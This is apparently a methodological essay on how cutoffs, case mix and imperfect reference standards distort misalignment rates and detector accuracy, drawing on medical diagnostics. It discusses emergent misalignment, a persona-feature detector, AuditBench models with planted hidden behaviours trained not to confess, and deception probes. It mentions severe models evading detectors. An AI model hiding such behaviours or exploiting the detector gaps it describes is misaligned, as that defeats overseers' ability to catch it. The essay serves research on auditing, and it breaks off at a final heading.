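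The study also excluded responses about the training data's subject. This reduced one model's misalignment rate from 33.7% to 22.6%. The rate for a second model, trained with a constraint meant to prevent misalignment, fell from 33.3% to 20.9%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

### When two models change places

Changing the cutoff can reverse which of two models has the higher misalignment rate if one gives fewer bad answers but worse ones. Suppose 10% of model A's answers score 10 and the rest score 90. Of model B's answers, 5% score 10, 15% score 35 and the rest score 90. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, A's rate is 10% and B's is 5%. With a cutoff of 40, A's rate is still 10%, but B's is 20%. Both orders are correct, because A gives severely misaligned answers more often, while B more often gives answers that are at least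 moderately misaligned.

Researchers can check whether the choice of cutoff changes which of two models has the higher misalignment rate by plotting the share of each model's responses that score below each possible cutoff. If one model's curve is never below the other's, no cutoff will reverse their order. If the curves cross, researchers who claim that one model is worse have to specify a cutoff or a range of cutoffs.

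For the EMERGE benchmark, Domingues and colleagues designed a broader test of whether the ranking of models depends on the cutoffs. They combine five alignment cutoffs, from 10 to 50, with three coherence cutoffs, from 30 to 70, and rank their eight models under each of the 15 combinations. They then calculate the rank correlation between each ranking and the one under the standard rule. This is a sensible test for a ranking, but with eight models, swapping two neighbours still leaves a rank correlation of 0.98, so a high correlation can hide a change that matters to someone choosing between two models.

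Some places in the ranking are more certain than others. Ministral-3-14B is well ahead of the next model, which has an overall shift of 0.306. The confidence intervals of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B overlap, so their order is uncertain even under the standard rule.

Schreiber and Goldstein went further and dropped the response cutoff. They compared two ways of deciding whether training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, one using its average score and the other using the share of its responses scoring below 3. The two methods agreed on all 23 training runs, and on 22 of 23 after a correction for the number of tests. The correlation between a model's size and its misalignment was 0.67 with average scores and 0.76 with the share below 3, so the choice of measure again changed the strength of the correlation but not its direction.

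The comparison of two judges can't show whether the labels would also stay the same with a different judge, because its 100 completions were chosen from several models to include similar numbers of low, middle and high scores. In this sample, both judges rated the insecure-code completions as better aligned on average than the secure-code ones, the reverse of what emergent misalignment would produce. Testing whether the labels change would require the second judge to score each model's full set of responses.

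### Checks for a reported rate

Across these studies, the direction of an effect usually stays the same when the cutoff changes, especially if the effect is large. The ranking of two models often stays the same too, provided that both are scored with the same judge and the same rule. The absolute rate and the size of the effect generally change. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend treating misalignment rates as relative measures, not as guarantees of safety. This is a problem for any developer with a fixed condition cutoff, because "below 6%" is a claim about an absolute rate. The developer has to specify the judge and the scoring rule along with the number.

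Someone with access to the scored responses can check a rate in this order:

1. Write down the full rule, including the judge's version, the response cutoff, whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts, the coherence floor and which responses are in the denominator.
2. Make a histogram of the judge's scores. If many of them are exactly at the cutoff, calculate the rate with and without them.
3. Recount with at least one lower and one higher cutoff. Choose cutoffs that have some of the judge's favourite scores between them, or the recount will change nothing.
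4. Change the coherence floor, and calculate the rate both as a share of all responses and as a share of the coherent ones. Do the same with and without refusals and responses on the subject of the training data.
5. Run a second judge on the same responses, and ask people to read a sample of those near the cutoff.
6. Compare the range of results with the claim. If the claim is that a model's rate is below 6%, the highest reasonable figure should be below 6%. If the claim is that one model is worse than another, the order should be the same each time, even if the rates are not.

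## Working out what the cutoff does to sensitivity and specificity

Once evaluators have a condition cutoff, they can measure how well a detector separates models above the cutoff from those below. But two teams that run the same detector on the same models will report different sensitivities and specificities if their condition cutoffs differ. The results also depend on how many mild and severe models are in the sample, and on how often the reference standard puts a model on the wrong side of the cutoff.

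### Two averages

Let s be a model's severity, such as its misalignment rate, and let π(s) be the chance that the test flags a model of that severity. (Here π is only a label, not the number 3.14.) A useful detector seldom flags mild models and usually flags severe ones, so π(s) rises with s. Let c be the condition cutoff, so that a model counts as misaligned if its severity is c or more. Then:

sensitivity = the average of π(s) over all models with s ≥ c

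specificity = 1 − the average of π(s) over all models with s < c

The cutoff decides which models go into which average. It has no effect on π(s), which depends only on the test.

Suppose π(s) never falls as severity increases, and a researcher raises c. The mildest models in the misaligned group now count as aligned. The test was no more likely to flag these models than any of those that remain. Sensitivity is the average of π(s) over the misaligned group, so it rises or stays the same when these models are removed.

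The same models are now the most severe in the aligned group, and the test is at least as likely to flag them as any other model there. Adding them cannot lower that group's average chance of being flagged, so specificity falls or stays the same. Raising the condition cutoff therefore cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity, as long as both groups still contain models.

### An example with five bands

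Suppose evaluators run a detector on 1,000 models, which they have sorted into five bands of severity.

| Severity band | Models | Chance of a flag | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mildest) | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| 1 | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| 2 | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| 4 (most severe) | 30 | 90% | 27 |

If the condition cutoff is at band 3, there are 100 misaligned models and the detector flags 83 of them, a sensitivity of 83.0%. It also flags 95 of the 900 aligned models, so its specificity is 89.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for each possible cutoff.

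| Lowest band that counts as misaligned | Misaligned models | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 33.6% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 250 | 57.2% | 95.3% | 80.3% |
| 3 | 100 | 83.0% | 89.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 90.0% | 84.4% | 15.2% |

The detector flags the same 178 models in every row. Raising the condition cutoff from band 1 to band 4 reduces the number of correct flags from 168 to 27. Positive predictive value can only fall or stay the same as the cutoff rises, because the total number of flags is fixed and the number of correct flags cannot increase. This is true even if π(s) does not rise with severity.

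A developer selling this detector could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90% by defining misalignment as band 4, or advertise that 94% of flags are correct by defining it as band 1. A buyer who sees only one of these figures, without the definition, learns very little.

The detector flags 17.8% of the models in both cases, although sensitivity rises from 57.2% to 83.0% and specificity falls from 95.3% to 89.4%. Lowering the test cutoff would also raise sensitivity and reduce specificity, but it would usually produce more flags. A reader who sees the two pairs of figures in separate reports may conclude that the second team used a lower test cutoff. Comparing the share of models flagged helps to distinguish the two explanations.

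The proof does not apply if severe models are better at avoiding detection. Suppose the models in band 4 hide their behaviour so well that the detector flags only 20% of them. Sensitivity is then 62% with the cutoff at band 3 and 20% at band 4. If sensitivity falls as evaluators raise the condition cutoff, they should check whether their detector misses the most severe models.

### The mix of mild and severe cases

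Sensitivity and specificity can also change when both cutoffs stay the same. If the five bands contained 200, 250, 350, 170 and 30 models, with the condition cutoff still at band 3 and each band's chance of a flag unchanged, sensitivity would be 81.5% and specificity 78.9%, compared with 83.0% and 89.4% in the original group.

Specificity falls by more than 10 percentage points because band 2, which the detector often flags, now makes up 44% of the aligned models instead of 17%. Sensitivity falls only slightly because the detector is about as likely to flag a model in band 3 as one in band 4.

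This is a spectrum effect, a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by the mix of mild and severe cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* traces the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, who warned that a study with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Many writers call it "spectrum bias", but the figures from a narrow group may be accurate for that group, and the mistake is to apply them to a different one.

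A genetic test for sickle cell anaemia detects the variant itself, so it should identify the disease equally well in mild and severe patients. For a graded condition, people close to the cutoff are harder to classify than people far from it, so any test looks worse in a sample with more people near the cutoff.

In *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018) isolated this effect with a simulated cholesterol test. They compared a hypothetical finger scan with a laboratory measurement, and counted 5.7 mmol/L or more as high on both. The first sample had 238 patients with cholesterol levels spread widely between 2.9 and 8.9. The second had 987 primary care patients, most with levels much closer to 5.7. The scan's measurement error was almost the same in both samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

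The scan's sensitivity was 95% in the first sample and 84% in the second. The likelihood ratios that Petraco and colleagues report imply that its specificity fell from 96% to about 81%. In their story, a safety committee withdraws the scan after its first year in primary care, although it measures cholesterol as well as before. A patient whose true level is almost exactly at the cutoff of 5.7 has about an even chance of being measured above or below it, so no realistic improvement in the scan would remove all the disagreements.

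### Comparing only the extremes

The effect is strongest when researchers leave out the middle of the range. If the evaluators in the five-band example compare only band 4 with band 0, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 98%. When they include all five bands, no condition cutoff gives both figures. Sensitivity reaches 90% only with the cutoff at band 4, where specificity is 84.4%, and specificity reaches 98% only with the cutoff at band 1, where sensitivity is 33.6%.

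Medical researchers often create this problem by recruiting patients with a known disease separately from healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 2021) explain that the patients tend to be unusually sick, which inflates sensitivity, and the volunteers unusually healthy, which inflates specificity. They cite Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 studies, in which this design overestimated a test's performance about threefold compared with recruiting everyone from the same population.

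Lijmer's team measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a flag among cases divided by the odds of a flag among non-cases. In the five-band example, this ratio is 441 when the evaluators compare only the two extreme bands. When they include the whole group, it is 41 with the cutoff at band 3 and at most 49 with any other cutoff.

Researchers can also lose the middle of the range by selecting which patients to include. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the legs of consecutive patients. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%. Studies that did not enroll consecutive patients reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities from 91.8% to 100%, possibly because they left out patients who were difficult to scan or had ambiguous results.

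Researchers who test detectors on model organisms and ordinary models face the same risk, since these may lie at opposite ends of the scale.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Textbooks often teach that predictive values depend on prevalence while sensitivity and specificity do not. For example, Fanshawe, Power and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe sensitivity and specificity as mathematically independent of prevalence and study design. This is correct if cases stay equally severe as they become more common. Severity is unlikely to stay the same when a condition is defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait, because whatever makes more people cross the cutoff usually also changes how many are close to it.

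Brenner and Gefeller modelled such conditions and found that sensitivity and specificity typically vary strongly with prevalence. Predictive values also vary, but usually by less than the textbook rule suggests.

In the five-band example, with the cutoff at band 3, prevalence is 10% in the first mix and 20% in the second. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, positive predictive value would have risen from 46.6% to 66.3%. It rises only to 49.1%, because the second mix also has many more borderline models that trigger false alarms. Combining a detector's sensitivity and specificity from one study with the prevalence in another population can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the share of flags that are correct.

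### Labels based on too few responses

The calculations so far assume that evaluators know each model's true severity. In practice they estimate it from a sample of responses, so they can easily mislabel a model close to the condition cutoff.

Suppose a model counts as misaligned if its misalignment rate is at least 10%. A model with a true rate of 8% should count as aligned. But if evaluators score only 100 independent responses, they will find 10 or more misaligned ones about 28% of the time and label the model misaligned. With 1,000 responses, they mislabel it about 1% of the time. Evaluators can also make the opposite error. With 100 responses, they label a model with a true rate of 12% as aligned about 23% of the time. A model with a true rate of 2% almost never gets the wrong label.

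These errors can make a good detector look poor. Suppose evaluators test a detector on the following 1,000 models.

| True misalignment rate | Models | Chance that the detector flags each | Chance of a "misaligned" label from 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 8% | 200 | 10% | 28% |
| 15% | 100 | 80% | 94% |

The detector's true sensitivity is 80%, because it flags 80 of the 100 models that are really above the cutoff. But with labels based on 100 responses, the evaluators label about 150 models misaligned, and about 56 of those labels are wrong. The detector correctly leaves most of the 56 unflagged, but the evaluators count these models as misses, so they measure a sensitivity of only 54%. With 1,000 responses per model, they would measure about 78%.

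Specificity is about 96% in both cases, because only a few of the roughly 850 models labelled "aligned" are misaligned. Measured sensitivity falls because 56 of the models labelled "misaligned", more than a third, are aligned. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, describe the general pattern that errors in the reference standard mainly reduce measured sensitivity when a condition is rare and measured specificity when it is common.

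Scoring more responses reduces only sampling error. If an LLM judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of deception as honesty, it will make the same mistake in a sample of any size.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Mistakes in the reference standard can make a detector look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the detector makes the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and the detector and the reference standard each have a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95%. Each then misses 10 misaligned models and wrongly flags 45 aligned ones. The table shows what evaluators would measure if the two made their mistakes independently, and if they made exactly the same ones.

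| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the detector | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Measured, with independent errors | 61.7% | 94.0% |
| Measured, with identical errors | 100% | 100% |

With independent errors, the reference standard labels 135 models misaligned, but only 90 of them really are. The detector flags 90% of those 90 and 5% of the other 45, so its measured sensitivity is 61.7%. Measured sensitivity is always an average over a group like this, where some of the supposed cases are really non-cases. As long as the test flags true cases more often than non-cases, including those non-cases lowers measured sensitivity. Missed cases among the supposed non-cases lower measured specificity in the same way.

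If the detector makes the same errors as the reference standard, the two agree about every model and the detector appears perfect, although it is wrong about 55 of them. Real tests usually fall between these extremes, so the net effect can be to overstate or understate the detector's accuracy.

In work on AI, errors shared by a detector and its reference standard have several likely sources. Both may use the same LLM judge or rely on the same unrepresentative sample of responses. A monitor trained on one judge's labels may repeat that judge's mistakes, and testing it against the same judge would count those mistakes as correct.

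In one version of this problem, which doctors call incorporation bias, the test result is part of the evidence for the diagnosis. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of scans for blocked brain shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. This probably made the scans look more accurate than they were.

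A test's measured specificity can be too low when the reference standard misses cases that the test finds. An early COVID-19 study compared chest scans with a single PCR test, which can be negative early in an infection, and measured a specificity of only 25% for the scans. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been infected patients whom the PCR test missed, so the true specificity may have been higher.

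Severity complicates the distinction between independent and shared errors. In the five-band example, suppose the reference standard misses half of the models in band 3, chosen at random, and makes no other mistakes. Measured specificity falls from 89.4% to 86.8%, but measured sensitivity rises from 83.0% to 84.6%. Sensitivity rises because the missed models are milder than those in band 4, and the detector was more likely to miss them too. For a graded condition, the test and the reference standard both tend to make more errors near the cutoff, so their errors can be related even if only severity connects them.

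### An expert panel that must say yes or no

Many diseases have no definitive test, so researchers ask a panel of experts to decide which patients have them. In the 2019 thesis *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, Jenniskens simulated what happens when such a panel must give a yes-or-no answer for every patient.

In the worked example, 400 of 1,000 people have the disease, and the index test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The panel sees the results of two other tests, but not the index test. One of these tests has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and the other has 90% for both, and their errors are independent. The panel correctly calculates each person's probability of disease and diagnoses everyone whose probability is at least 50%.

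| Results the panel sees | People | Really ill | Probability of disease | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 300 | 288 | 96% | Ill |
| Only the better test positive | 120 | 72 | 60% | Ill |
| Only the weaker test positive | 140 | 32 | 23% | Not ill |
| Both tests negative | 440 | 8 | 2% | Not ill |

The panel makes the best use of its information but is still wrong about 100 people, wrongly diagnosing 60 of them as ill. Most of these errors are among the 260 people with one positive and one negative result. The panel knows that these cases are uncertain, but its yes-or-no answers don't record this. Measured against those answers, the index test has a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 75.9%.

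In the main simulation, 20% of people had the disease and the panel saw four tests, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. The same index test had a measured sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 75% in this setup. Giving the panel more tests or more accurate ones reduced the bias.

*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* finds that when a reference standard combines several tests by a fixed rule, adding another test can make it less accurate. For example, if any positive result counts as disease, each added test brings its own false positives.

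Changing the prevalence in Jenniskens's simulation had an irregular effect. A person with three positive results out of four has a 58% probability of disease at a prevalence of 20% but only 38% at 10%, so the panel's answer for everyone with that pattern changes from yes to no. By the same calculation, the index test's measured sensitivity is about 66% at a prevalence of 10%, 60% at 20% and 70% at 40%. A researcher who saw these three figures in three hospitals might look for differences in how staff used the test, when the only difference was the proportion of patients who were sick.

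Jenniskens advises against leaving out people the panel is unsure about, because that would leave only easy cases for the index test. In the five-band example with the cutoff at band 3, leaving out the 150 models in band 2 would raise specificity from 89.4% to 95.3% without improving the detector.

The simulation assumes that each person either has the disease or does not, and that only the panel's knowledge comes in degrees. Misalignment itself also comes in degrees, so members of a panel judging an AI model could agree on how severely misaligned it is and still disagree on whether to label it misaligned.

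### Blood clots and the Wells score

Dichotomizing one test can also change the apparent accuracy of another. *Meta‐analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard* (Cerullo, Jones and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed 11 studies of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. Each of the 4,096 patients had three tests: an ultrasound scan, which the original studies used as the reference standard; a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that clots release; and the Wells score, a questionnaire that puts patients at low, moderate or high risk.

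Ultrasound misses some clots, so Cerullo and colleagues used a latent class model, which does not assume that any single test is always right. The model uses the combinations of results from all three tests to estimate how many patients have a clot and how accurate each test is. Simpler latent class models accept only yes-or-no results, so Cerullo and colleagues tried both ways of dichotomizing the Wells score for use in them.

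| Wells results counted as positive | Ultrasound sensitivity | D-dimer specificity |
|---|---|---|
| High risk only | 80% | 69% |
| Moderate or high risk | 69% | 76% |

The ultrasound scans and blood tests were the same in both analyses, but their estimated accuracy changed because the model used the Wells score to help work out who had a clot. Lowering the Wells score cutoff also raised the estimated prevalence in most of the studies. The margins of error are wide and overlap (70% to 88% and 56% to 82% for ultrasound sensitivity), but both analyses use the same patients, so different samples cannot explain the gap. When Cerullo and colleagues allowed the tests' errors to be related, the gap in ultrasound sensitivity narrowed from 11 to 9 percentage points.

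They then kept all three levels of the Wells score and compared two assumptions about ultrasound. The D-dimer blood test had a specificity of 63% when they treated ultrasound as perfect and 72% when they allowed for ultrasound errors. This difference would be expected if the blood test detects some clots that ultrasound misses, because treating ultrasound as perfect counts those correct results as false alarms. The model that allowed for errors in ultrasound, and for related errors among the tests, fitted the data best.

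This result is weaker evidence about condition cutoffs than the five-band example, because the Wells score is a test and not the disease. Cerullo and colleagues also had to supply prior estimates of ultrasound's accuracy from earlier research. Still, an evaluator who combines several imperfect audits to decide which models are misaligned could likewise find that a cutoff on one audit affects the measured accuracy of the others.

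Latent class models also assume that all the tests correspond to the same underlying disease state, as Menten and Lesaffre (2015) point out in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. This assumption may not hold for misalignment. If one audit looks for deception and another for harmful advice, a latent class model will still produce accuracy figures for both, but it may be unclear what condition the figures refer to.

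### One depression questionnaire, three interviews

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. It asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more out of 27 usually counts as a positive result. Researchers measure its accuracy by comparing its results with those of a diagnostic interview, but they don't all use the same kind of interview.

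In a semistructured interview, a trained clinician asks standard questions, follows them up and uses judgement. In a fully structured interview, someone without clinical training reads out a script. The MINI is a short, fully structured interview designed to include too many people rather than too few.

Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, pooled the individual results of 17,357 participants from 58 studies and analysed the three kinds of interview separately. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, extended the analysis to 100 studies and 44,503 participants. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for a score of 10 or more.

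| Reference interview | Levis and colleagues | Negeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semistructured | 88% / 85% | 85% / 85% |
| Fully structured (not MINI) | 70% / 84% | 64% / 88% |
| MINI | 77% / 87% | 74% / 89% |

Every row uses the same questionnaire and cutoff, but in the larger analysis the questionnaire misses 15% of people diagnosed with depression by one reference standard and 36% of those diagnosed by another.

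Levis and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in which people each interview diagnoses. Among people with similar symptom scores, the MINI diagnoses about twice as many as other fully structured interviews do. The extra cases are likely to include many people with mild symptoms, who often score below 10 on the PHQ-9. Using the MINI is therefore a little like lowering the condition cutoff, which should reduce sensitivity and raise specificity. Both analyses show this pattern, although in the first, the differences between the MINI and semistructured interviews could have been due to chance.

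Compared with semistructured interviews, the other fully structured interviews seem to diagnose more people with few symptoms and fewer people with many symptoms. No single change of cutoff could do both, so this looks more like error in the reference standard than a different cutoff. Levis and colleagues also report that agreement between repeated interviews, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 for a leading semistructured interview and 0.52 for a leading fully structured one. However, each figure comes from 60 people or fewer.

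Different studies used different interviews, so some of the gap may come from differences between their participants. In the studies that Levis and colleagues pooled, 14% of participants given semistructured interviews were classified as having major depression, compared with 11% of those given fully structured interviews and 19% of those given the MINI. These percentages depend on the interviews as well as the participants, so we can't tell from them how much the groups differed.

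An earlier meta-analysis combined all the interviews and reported a sensitivity of 78%, which is 10 percentage points below what Levis and colleagues found for the interviews closest to a clinician's diagnosis. That average doesn't describe how the PHQ-9 performs against any particular definition of depression.

The choice of interview also affects which test cutoff looks best. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 cutoff with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity was 10 for semistructured interviews but 8 for the other two kinds. A clinic that adopted 8 based on MINI studies would refer more people for assessment than with a cutoff of 10. Measured against semistructured interviews, specificity would be 74% instead of 85%, so 26 of every 100 people without depression would get a false alarm instead of 15.

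## What detectors and audits show on mild and severe cases

Researchers have tested detectors of AI misalignment on very different samples. Some studies compare badly misaligned models with models that almost never misbehave, and others include no aligned models. Readers can often work out from the published details how much the results show about milder cases.

### The toxic persona detector

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a single internal feature separated all the misaligned fine-tunes they examined from all the aligned ones. This feature, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. To use it as a detector, they gave GPT-4o the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the feature's average activation had increased.

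On these models, a test cutoff placed between the two groups gives 100% sensitivity and specificity. But the aligned models had misalignment scores of exactly 0%, so the controls included no mildly misaligned models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on four smaller open models, training each on good and on bad medical, legal and security advice. Bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, so the OpenAI result is not unique to GPT-4o. The 12 models trained on good advice had misalignment rates of 0% to 0.42%, or at most one bad answer in 240, while the 12 trained on bad advice had rates of 16.67% to 35%. Any cutoff from 1% to 16% for calling a model misaligned would separate the two groups, so a detector's accuracy on these models would not depend on which of these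 cutoffs is used.

Wang and colleagues also knew which models were misaligned when they chose their features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much each one's activation had risen in nine misaligned models, then looked among the top 1,000 for features that produced misaligned answers when strengthened. A feature chosen this way was likely to separate those models from aligned ones. This is less of a problem because they report that one misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features. They still describe their study as a fairly easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognize it, and they could compare each model with a copy from just before a short fine-tune.

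### A raised reading at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues tested some intermediate cases by mixing good and bad training data. Each training set had 6,000 examples, with varying shares of insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. At 5% bad data, or 300 examples, the activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

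Whether this early rise is a mistake depends on where the cutoff for the condition is set. Suppose evaluators train 40 models on secure code, 30 on code that is 5% insecure and 30 on code that is 75% insecure. The detector flags all 60 models trained on any insecure code, but only the 30 trained on the 75% insecure code give misaligned answers to the test prompts.

| Lowest severity that counts as misaligned | Misaligned models | Sensitivity | Specificity |
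|---|---|---|---|
| Some misaligned answers to the test prompts | 30 | 100% | 57.1% |
| Any shift towards misbehaviour, even if the prompts don't reveal it | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The detector raises 30 false alarms with the higher cutoff. With the lower one, the same 30 flags are early detections, and the test prompts have a sensitivity of only 50%. The second row assumes that 5% insecure code moves a model towards misbehaviour, and evaluators would need evidence for that.

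Collecting more answers could be a first step. If only one answer to each of the 44 prompts was scored and none was misaligned, the model's true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as 6.6%. Several thousand answers would show whether the model misbehaves rarely or has no detectable misbehavior.

They could also ask about other behaviours. Wang and colleagues' models that learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main measure but misbehaved in other ways. One, a version of GPT-4o, had a higher toxic persona reading than a similar model that didn't cheat, though a lower one than broadly misaligned models. Someone who looked only at the main measure would have called the higher reading a false positive. The toxic persona feature may accompany some of the misbehaviour without causing it, since strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o did not increase one form of deception, in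 which the model confidently answers questions that require tools it lacks.

Calling a detection "early" also implies that the model will get worse. The mixture experiment can't show this, because it produced a separate model for each mixture and didn't follow a 5% model to see whether it became misaligned. Doctors follow people with slightly abnormal results to see who falls ill. Evaluators could similarly continue training models with raised and normal readings on the same new data, and see whether those with raised readings become misaligned more often.

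Testing harmless fine-tunes would help too. A feature that responds to villains' speech might rise in a model trained to write crime fiction. If it rose as much there as in the 5% models, a raised reading would be weak evidence of danger. A developer could reasonably search the training data after a raised reading even before anyone has settled the question, since a search is much less drastic than withholding the model.

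### AuditBench

The toxic persona detector checks for a known problem, but an investigator auditing a model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for testing such audits, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of the models flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

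The benchmark measures a behaviour's strength using 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. A language model scores each response out of 10, and strength is the share of scenarios that score 5 or more. The benchmark sets no minimum strength for a model to count as a case, because every model counts as one. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which gave the model many scraps of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

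The success rates behind that average varied widely by training method. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. All four groups are the same size, so the overall figure implies a success rate of about 31% on models trained on conversations. Across all the tools, the average was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. A benchmark with a different mix of training methods would have given a different overall average, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which method best represents future models.

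These success rates are a strict measure of sensitivity, because an agent that correctly suspects a problem but names the wrong behaviour fails. The benchmark can't measure specificity, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent must also make ten guesses whatever it finds, so it would presumably report ten behaviours in an ordinary model too. To measure specificity, researchers would have to add ordinary models and let the agent report that it found nothing.

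False alarms could be common. One tool pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, but models steered this way often falsely confessed to misalignment. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In this benchmark a false lead only wastes the agent's time, but in a real audit it could end up in the report.

It remains unclear whether stronger behaviours are easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues chart behaviour strength and audit success separately for every model, but their analysis focuses on tools and training methods. A reader could pair the two sets of values, but the result would be hard to interpret because each behaviour has only four models, which differ in training as well as strength.

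An audit's success may also depend more on how often a behaviour comes up in normal use than on how strong it is in scenarios tailored to trigger it. One planted behaviour, for example, is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. A model could do this in all 50 tailored scenarios and still seem normal in almost any other conversation, and the auditing agent rarely discovered it by chatting. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary answers.

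### Honest answers that resemble lies

Even when a study includes controls, they can be too easy. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained them for Llama 3.3 70B, one on facts that the model completed honestly or dishonestly, the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues wrote new tests in which the model often says something false without trying to mislead anyone. In one, the model plays an actor who has to recite a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

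| Kind of honest answer | Share the probes flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% |

On the first group of tests, the probes' specificity is 13% or less, which means they flag at least 87% of the harmless answers that look like lies. If deception requires an intention to mislead, these answers have zero severity rather than low severity, so the chance of a flag cannot depend on severity alone. Evaluators who tested the probes on lies ranging from slight to serious would miss this problem unless they also included such answers.

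The lower rates also need careful interpretation, because at least some answers in the alien test contain no falsehood for a probe to detect. In the published example, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country.

A probe's overall specificity depends on how people use the model. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary honest answers and 90% of honest role-play. Its specificity is about 90% if a tenth of honest answers are role-play, but about 55% on a storytelling app where half are.

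Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes. They averaged each probe's readings over the whole answer, whereas the fact-completion probe's developers had applied it to unfinished statements. Their advice to include false but honest answers among the controls applies to any deception detector.

### An LLM judge against human labels

Easy controls can flatter an LLM judge too. The sensitivity of 85.1% and specificity of 98.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, mentioned earlier, come from *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, an August 2026 study of models that misbehave after reading harmful advice in a prompt. Two people labelled 320 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled their six disagreements. The published rates imply these counts:

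| | People: misaligned | People: not misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: misaligned | 40 | 3 |
| Judge: not misaligned | 7 | 270 |

The sensitivity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 73.2% to 95.3%) because only 47 answers were misaligned. Half of the 320 answers came from prompts that presented the harmful advice as quoted documents, which hardly affected the model. People labeled one of those 160 answers misaligned, and the judge flagged none. Without these easy negatives, the judge's specificity would fall from 98.9% to 97.4%, which is still high.

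The judge did much worse in a second audit of 80 answers, mostly from new experimental conditions. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, among them ten answers that the judge had scored close to the cutoff or rejected as incoherent. One person labelled all 80 without knowing the conditions, agreed with the judge on all 14 answers it had labelled misaligned, and found 20 more. In this sample, the judge's sensitivity was 41% and its specificity was 100%.

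The ten hardest answers can account for at most half of the 20 misses. The rest came from conditions that the first audit did not cover. For example, when the researchers told Google's Gemini to continue the pattern in earlier harmful messages, the human rater considered all 11 sampled answers misaligned, but the judge flagged only two. The labels come from one rater and a small sample that was not designed to be representative, so 41% is not a general estimate. But the judge and its cutoffs had not changed, which is a good reason to check a judge again whenever the kind of answer changes. The researchers call their misalignment rates for the new conditions conservative because the judge missed so many bad answers.

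### Building a graded test set

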